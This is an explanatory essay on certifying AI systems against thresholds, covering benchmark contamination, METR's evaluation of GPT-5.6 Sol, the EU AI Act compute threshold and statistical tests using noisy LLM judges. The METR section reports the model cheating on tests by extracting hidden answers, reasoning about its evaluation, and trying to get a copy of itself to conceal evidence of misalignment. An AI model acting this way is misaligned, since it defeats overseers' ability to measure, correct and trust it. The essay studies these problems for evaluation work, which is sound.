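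OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description. This proves that they had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained from it. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them without remembering anything.

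If the target is the ability to fix unfamiliar software, a threshold on this benchmark can lead to both errors. A good system can miss the threshold because of faulty tests, and a weaker one can reach it by remembering the solutions. Running the same 500 problems again doesn't correct either error, because the same faults are present each time.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later retracted that recommendation too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and researchers found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1% broken. Even by the lower count, at most 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Some of those passes may still be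 correct, since a model can write good code for a task with bad tests.

Some tests were too lenient and could pass an incomplete solution. The first review found this fault in 4.1% of tasks, while the engineers found it in 9.4%. The two groups therefore disagreed about what a correct test should require, although both found too many lenient tests.

### Three scores for one model

An evaluator also has to decide what to do when a system cheats. METR (2026) faced this decision in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

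METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put code into its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts:

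| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of at least 40 hours. The model would be exempt only if cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule.

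How to score attempts in which the model cheated depends on what the score should measure. If it should measure how much work a user can rely on the model to do as instructed, cheating should count as failure. But if it should measure how capable the model could be, counting cheating as failure may give too low a score, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Excluding these attempts avoids assuming that it couldn't, but left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can get a pass in this environment, which is weak evidence of how it would do on tasks with no hidden answer to find.

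METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's text before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

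### When a system recognises the test

All these scores are useful only if a system behaves the same way in use as it does in testing. A model that can distinguish testing from use might behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. This makes it plausible that the model behaves better when it recognises a test. But METR did not report comparing the model's behaviour in tests it recognised with its behaviour in ordinary use, so the evidence doesn't establish whether this made any of the model's test scores too favourable, or by how much.

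The effect could be large. Suppose a chatbot gives violating answers to 5% of harmful requests in ordinary use, but recognises a fraction $q$ of the test prompts and never gives a violating answer to those. If it treats the rest as ordinary requests, the evaluator measures a rate of

$$5\% \times (1-q)$$

With $q = 0.8$, the measured rate is 1%. With $q = 0.98$, it is 0.1%, which meets AILuminate's limit for Excellent if the evaluators make no mistakes. More test prompts of the same kind would only make this estimate more precise. The evaluator would need prompts that the model can't distinguish from real use, or evidence from real use.

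METR also says that much lower misbehaviour scores in later models could make it more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. It found the overt cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour and would probably also have detected worse.

A simple threshold for detected misbehaviour is hard to defend, because a fall from 5% to 0.1% could come from better training or from better concealment, and both would raise the score. To tell which it was, evaluators would need to know how the developer trained and monitored the model. METR notes that an ordinary test before release can't settle this, because settling it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

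### A threshold that leads to more scrutiny

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models have extra duties, including testing the models, reducing their risks and reporting serious incidents.

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it takes about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the threshold. The developer can calculate the estimate before training starts.

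Computation is a crude proxy for capability, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation. The law lets a developer whose model exceeds the threshold argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to the public or the market. The European Commission can accept or reject the argument. It can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as the model's capabilities or number of users. The Commission can change the threshold and add other indicators as the technology develops.

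Exceeding this threshold doesn't certify anything. If the proxy overrates a model, the developer has to do extra work, but nobody is falsely assured that the model is safe. It is more dangerous if a capable model stays below the threshold and the Commission doesn't notice it. Developers who want to avoid the duties also have a reason to keep their score low, whereas developers who want a certificate try to raise their score.

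### Published safety claims

Companies also publish evaluation results without any threshold. In a table, Agarwal lists four such claims and the property that each evaluation fails to establish. Agarwal uses the table to make the reasonable point that good results on some prompts don't guarantee good results on all others, without accusing the companies of making false statements. But the table's labels are less reliable than this general point.

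The first claim is that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal says this doesn't establish soundness, because OpenAI used an internal set of prompts and the result puts no bound on behaviour outside that set. The second claim is that Google's Gemini Ultra achieved top scores on safety benchmarks. Agarwal says this lacks *completeness*, because the benchmarks don't cover all behaviour. Both objections describe the same limitation, and "completeness" is the wrong term for it. By Agarwal's own definition, completeness fails when a verifier rejects an aligned system, and neither claim involves rejecting a system.

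The GPT-4 claim doesn't include a pass mark either. An 82% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 9% or from 1% to 0.18%, and a buyer with a fixed limit on harmful answers would need to know which.

The third claim concerns Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback from another model that applies written principles. Agarwal quotes the result as "broadly safe" and says it establishes neither soundness nor completeness. Again, the table gives no rule for accepting or rejecting a system, so it isn't clear what would count as a failure of either.

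The last claim is about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback from another model that applies written principles. Agarwal quotes the result as "broadly safe" and says it establishes neither soundness nor completeness. As with the GPT-4 claim, the table gives no rule for accepting or rejecting a system, so it isn't clear what would count as a failure of soundness or completeness.

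## Setting the threshold with human labels

An evaluator who can't prove that a scorer is accurate can still measure how often it is wrong. People label a small sample of responses, and the evaluator compares their labels with the scorer's and adjusts the threshold accordingly. A bad system can still pass by chance, so this isn't a guarantee in Agarwal's sense, but the evaluator can limit the probability of that in advance.

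*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) develops such a procedure for a judge that marks each response as acceptable or as a failure. The certificate states that the system's true failure rate $R$, the share of its responses that human labellers would call failures, is below a limit $\alpha$. The evaluator has a small set of responses with human labels and a much larger set that only the judge has labelled.

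The procedure is a hypothesis test. It assumes that the system is bad, $R \ge \alpha$, and certifies the system only if the judge's results would be very unlikely under that assumption. The significance level, 5% in the examples below, sets how unlikely they must be. A bad system then has at most about a 5% chance of being certified. The share of certificates that are false can be higher than 5%, because it also depends on how many of the systems tested are bad.

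### Converting the limit

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that it flags. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. If a system fails at rate $R$, the judge flags a share

$$R_J = \text{TPR}\cdot R + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-R) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,R$$

of its responses. Setting $R=\alpha$ gives the converted limit:

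$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

If the judge is more likely to flag a failure than an acceptable response, a system's failure rate is below the limit $\alpha$ exactly when the judge's long-run flag rate is below $\alpha'$.

Suppose the limit is 5%, and an evaluator simply requires the judge to flag fewer than 5% of responses. The table shows what two made-up judges would do:

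| | TPR 0.85, FPR 0.05 | TPR 0.50, FPR 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged if the system never fails | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Flagged if it fails 1% of the time | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Flagged if it fails 5% of the time ($\alpha'$) | 9.0% | 3.45% |
| Failure rate at which the judge flags 5% | 0% | 8.2% |

With the first judge, the simple rule rejects nearly every good system. Even a flawless system would pass only about half the time, and one that fails 1% of the time would have about a 0.03% chance of passing a test of 10,000 responses. With the second judge, the same rule, with the same limit and threshold, issues false certificates because it admits systems with failure rates up to about 8.2%.

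### Allowing for uncertainty about the judge

The evaluator only has estimates of TPR and FPR, so Feng and colleagues lower the threshold to allow for error. Suppose the judge has labelled $n_J$ responses, and the human-labelled set contains $n_1$ failures and $n_0$ acceptable responses. At a significance level of 5%, the system passes if the judge flags less than

$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \alpha^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

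where the evaluator fills in the estimated rates. The first term under the root is the sampling error in the judged set. The other two come from estimating the judge's error rates.

For the first judge, with 10,000 judged responses and 1,000 human labels, 50 of them failures, the root comes to 0.0077 and the threshold is 9% − 1.3% = 7.7%. About three quarters of the variance under the root comes from uncertainty about FPR, which more judged responses don't reduce, so even ten million of them would raise the threshold only to 7.8%. For the second judge, the same sample sizes give a threshold of about 2.6%.

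Feng and colleagues' theorem bounds the chance of a false certificate by the significance level plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow. They call this a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem doesn't give the size of that term. They acknowledge that the normal approximation behind the formula may be poor when labels are very few or failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial bounds for such cases.

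In one of their examples, a test using 25 labelled tweets passed a hate-speech classifier that misjudged 41% of tweets, although the limit was 30%. Among the labelled tweets, the judge flagged all 8 of the classifier's errors and 9 of its 17 correct decisions, giving an estimated TPR of 100% and an FPR of 53%. With these estimates, the 30% limit on errors converted to a 67% limit on the share of tweets flagged, and the judge flagged only 44.7% of the large set.

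These numbers can't all be right, because a judge that flags every error and 53% of everything else would flag more than half of any large set. Solving for the failure rate gives about −17%, so the evaluator should have realized that the estimated FPR was too high. The formula also left out the uncertainty in the estimated TPR, because $\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})$ is zero when the judge catches every failure in the sample, even if there were only eight.

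### When the judge is worth using

The evaluator could ignore the judge and use only the human labels. With 1,000 labels and a 5% limit, the standard test certifies a system if people find failures in fewer than about 3.9% of its responses. The judge-based threshold of 7.7% is stricter, since it corresponds to an estimated failure rate of 3.4%. A system with a true failure rate of 3% would pass the human-only test about 94% of the time and the judge-based test about 65% of the time. In this case, adding 10,000 judged responses makes the certificate less complete without making it more reliable.

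This happens because the judge-based test uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. In the example, people found 50 failures in 1,000 responses. If the system under test wrote those responses, its estimated failure rate is 5%, and the human-only test would deny the certificate. The judge-based test would still grant the certificate if the judge flagged fewer than 7.7% of the other responses.

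Feng and colleagues prove when the judge helps. With many human labels and a practically unlimited number of judged responses, their test rejects fewer good systems than the human-only test if and only if

$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2 > \frac{1}{R(1-R)}\left[\alpha^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{R} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-R}\right]$$

For a system that fails 2% of the time and the judge with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.05, the left side is 0.64 and the right side is about 3. A judge with a TPR of 0.95 would need an FPR below about 0.012. So a strict limit requires a very accurate judge, especially when the system's failure rate is far below the limit.

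The simulations used a more lenient limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judged responses. A judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 clearly reduced false rejections compared with human labels alone. With an FPR of 0.50, it no longer had this advantage. False certificates stayed below 5% even with an FPR of about 0.70, because the threshold became too strict for most systems to pass.

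The tests on real data covered two small language models that classified toxic comments and hate speech, and a third, Alpaca-7B, whose responses people had labelled as safe or unsafe. For each combination of system and judge, Feng and colleagues drew new samples 1,000 times and counted the wrong verdicts. The results broadly matched the theory, with false certificates staying near or below 5% and good judges reducing false rejections. But the human-labelled and judge-labelled samples always came from the same dataset and system, so the test design made the judge's error rates the same in both.

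A judge with *known* error rates would do better still. In the 5% example, its threshold would be 8.5%, equivalent to an estimated failure rate of 4.4%, instead of 7.7%. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap. More human labels narrow the gap. So does assuming that the error rates lie in some range, such as a TPR of at least 0.8, but more bad systems may pass if the assumption is wrong.

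### Prediction-powered inference

Another family of methods, prediction-powered inference (PPI), uses the human labels to correct the judge's average directly. As *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains, it combines a few human ratings with many automatic ones to produce a confidence interval for the average human rating. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the yes-or-no case. Applied to failures, the estimate is

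$$\hat{R} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{judged}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the failure rate people found in the labelled set, and the two $\hat{p}$ terms are the shares the judge flagged in the judged set and the labelled set. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the human labels. The original method sets $\lambda = 1$, and a later version, PPI++, chooses the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise.

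Suppose people find failures in 5% of the labelled responses and the judge flags 9% of the same responses, so the judge overstates the failure rate by four percentage points. If the judge flags 8% of the large set, the original PPI subtracts those four points and estimates a failure rate of 4%. In the example with 10,000 judged responses and 1,000 human labels, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.42, and PPI++ estimates $5\% + 0.42\times(8\%-9\%) \approx 4.6\%$.

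An evaluator can turn each estimate into a test against the 5% limit. The table shows how low the estimated failure rate has to be for a certificate, with the uncertainty calculated for a system exactly at the limit:

| Method | Estimated failure rate must be below |
|---|---|
| Judge with known error rates | 4.4% |
| PPI++ | 4.1% |
| Human labels alone | 3.9% |
| Original PPI | 3.7% |
| Test by Feng and colleagues | 3.4% |

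PPI++ makes the 1,000 human labels about as useful as 1,500 would be on their own, a modest gain from 10,000 judged responses.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, even the original PPI has a smaller variance than an estimate that converts the judge's flag rate using estimated error rates, as the test by Feng and colleagues does. They also show that PPI++ is as precise as any method can be in this setting without outside information. For yes-or-no labels and large samples, the proof makes it unlikely that combining PPI with a model of the judge's errors would close the oracle gap, as Feng and colleagues hope it might, unless the evaluator already knows something about the judge. Feng and colleagues accept the loss of precision because estimates of TPR and FPR help people choose a judge, but an evaluator could calculate these rates as a diagnostic and still use PPI++ for the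 verdict.

### Guarantees for single responses

The methods so far certify a system's average. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) instead selects individual responses that people can probably trust. It trains a predictor of whether a response meets some criterion and uses labelled examples to set a cut-off. The method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of unacceptable responses among those selected.

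The paper's example is a model that writes radiology reports. Suppose it writes 1,000 reports and 600 are acceptable. With the false discovery rate limited to 5%, the method might select 300 reports, of which at most 15 on average would be unacceptable. Human experts could check the other 700. This guarantee would be useful to the hospital, but the model itself would not get a certificate for a 5% failure limit, because 40% of its reports are unacceptable.

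The strength of such a guarantee depends on whether it counts errors as a share of all inputs or only of approvals. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces a slow but sound check of single predictions with a fast proxy. The sound check establishes that no allowed change to an input can flip a model's prediction. The paper's guarantee limits how often the proxy approves an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped, as a share of all inputs. If that limit is 5% and the proxy approves only 10% of inputs, half of its approvals could be wrong. A 5% limit on the false discovery rate, the share of approvals that are wrong, would not allow this.

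Guarantees also differ in how they protect against an unrepresentative calibration set. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts conformal methods, which bound the expected loss on average, with Seldonian algorithms, which return a system only if it satisfies a constraint with high probability. An average error rate of 5% could mean no errors with nine calibration sets out of ten and an error rate of 50% with the tenth. A high-probability guarantee limits how often a calibration set leads to such a high error rate.

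*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the Seldonian approach to language models. If the data are insufficient to show that expected harm is below a limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Like the "undecided" verdict for scores near a threshold, this avoids issuing a certificate based on weak evidence.

### Proxy data in a statistical certificate

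These guarantees depend on how the evaluator obtained the data. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, examines alignment methods designed to guarantee that a system satisfies a constraint with a given probability. According to the paper, learned evaluators and inferred feedback can create dependencies that violate the assumptions behind these guarantees, so a system can seem statistically certified and still break the constraint. The paper also derives sufficient conditions for restoring a valid certificate.

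Suppose an evaluator treats 10,000 judge labels as if they were human labels. They all share the judge's mistakes, so they aren't independent observations of the target. At a 5% limit and 5% significance, the evaluator would certify any system with fewer than about 4.6% flagged responses. The judge with a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.01 flags about 4.4% of responses from a system that fails 7% of the time. That system would pass in about 85% of attempts, although the stated chance of a false certificate is 5%.

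Reusing human labels causes a similar problem. *ProxyGuard* (2026), which tests whether conclusions from substitute data hold for the real target, requires an audit sample that nobody used to build the proxy, fit the model or choose the threshold. If each judge had a 5% chance of giving a false certificate, and a developer tried ten and reported the one that passed the system, that chance would rise to about 40% with independent errors. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on separate data or dividing the significance level by the number of judges tried. With ten judges, dividing the significance level would lower the threshold in the first example from 7.7% to 7.0%.

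A labelled test set can also leak into training, as problems from SWE-bench Verified did. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) calls for fresh, independent samples to avoid this, but notes that this may take a lot of work.

### Each system may need its own labels

TPR and FPR look like properties of the judge, so it is tempting to measure them once and use them for every system. This would make a common threshold cheap again, but it works only if the judge makes the same mistakes about every system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. These are the results for biology:

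| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the judge rejected | 25% | 1% |
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Share that the judge accepted | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy after correction with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | 80.6% | 66.5% |

Suppose a certificate requires an accuracy of 75%. Gemma meets this requirement and Qwen doesn't, but with the judge's uncorrected scores, Gemma would be rejected and Qwen certified. If both scores were corrected with Qwen's error rates, both models would be rejected. With PPI++ and labels for each model, both estimates fall on the correct side of the threshold, although Qwen's 95% confidence interval, from 61.1% to 71.5%, just misses its true accuracy.

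The estimate of 24.4% for Gemma follows from the formula for the converted limit. The judge flagged 30.1% of Gemma's answers. It flagged only 1.2% of Qwen's correct answers and 39.5% of its wrong ones, so using Qwen's rates for Gemma gives a failure rate of

$$\frac{0.301-0.012}{0.395-0.012} \approx 0.755$$

The true rate was 0.234. Most of the flagged answers were correct answers that the judge had rejected, but an estimate that uses the borrowed rates counts nearly all of them as failures. Dividing by TPR − FPR amplifies any error in the judge's estimated rates, especially when the judge is poor at distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

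Using a judge's error rates from one system to certify another can also produce false certificates. Suppose the judge flags 85% of failures from any system, but flags 5% of one system's acceptable responses and only 1% of another's. Calibrating on the first system gives the earlier threshold of 7.7%. The second system could meet that threshold with a failure rate of up to about 8%.

Fiedler suggests comparing the judge's error rates across systems before sharing them. This requires human labels for each system, so sharing saves fewer labels. Even if the comparison finds no clear difference, the corrected scores can still be wrong. In mathematics, the judge's overall quality differed between the two models by an amount small enough to be chance. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but the correction with shared error rates estimated that Gemma was 8.9 points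 behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

PPI++ avoids the problem only if it has separate labels for each system. Fiedler shows that when labels are shared between systems, PPI++ becomes the same formula as the correction with shared error rates. An evaluator who wants 1,000 labels for each of 50 systems needs 50,000 labels, which would take more than 4,000 hours at five minutes each. The labels may also no longer apply after a developer updates a system, particularly if the update involved training against the judge.

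### From the test to actual use

The judge's mistakes also depend on the subject. Fiedler's measurements for Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 differ a great deal between four fields:

| Subject | Correct answers that the judge rejected | Wrong answers that the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1% | 40% |
| Mathematics | 5% | 57% |
| Law | 16% | 34% |
| Engineering | 35% | 80% |

An evaluator who calibrated the judge on biology would have the wrong error rates for a system used mostly for engineering, even with the same judge and system. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies this kind of transfer between subjects and points out that it can fail even when no one optimises against the judge.

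The failure rate also changes between subjects. Qwen answered 28% of the biology questions and 69% of the law questions incorrectly, so a biology certificate wouldn't be valid for law even with a perfect judge. An evaluator can label a sample from actual use, or test each subject separately and require a pass in all of them. But testing four subjects with 1,000 labels each takes as many labels as certifying four systems in one subject.

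### What the human labels measure

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. Feng and colleagues state that their certificate is relative to the labels provided, so it inherits any bias in them, and that statistical validity doesn't guarantee moral correctness. They also note that labellers often disagree on subjective tasks such as judging safety, so future methods may have to treat the true label as unobserved.

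Suppose labellers miss 20% of failures but never flag an acceptable response. A system with a labelled failure rate of 5% then has a true failure rate of 6.25%. If experts recheck some of the labels, an evaluator can correct for this with the same formula that converted the judge's limit. But rechecking won't reveal a kind of failure that nobody recognises, such as flattery that labellers enjoy.

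### Rare failures need many labels

If the limit is one failure in 1,000 responses, 1,000 human-labeled responses from a system at the limit would include about one failure. That is too few to estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of failures it catches. Getting 50 failures would take about 50,000 labels. Evaluators could look for failures among the responses that the judge flags, but this sample would leave out the failures that the judge misses, which are needed to estimate TPR.

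False alarms are an even bigger obstacle. A judge with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.05 flags 5% of the responses from a perfect system and 5.08% of the responses from a system at the limit. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to know the FPR very precisely. Even with unlimited judged responses, the evaluator needs about 200,000 human labels to give a perfect system a 50% chance of passing Feng and colleagues' test. With human labels alone, about 3,000 responses with no failures are enough to certify a system at the same significance level.
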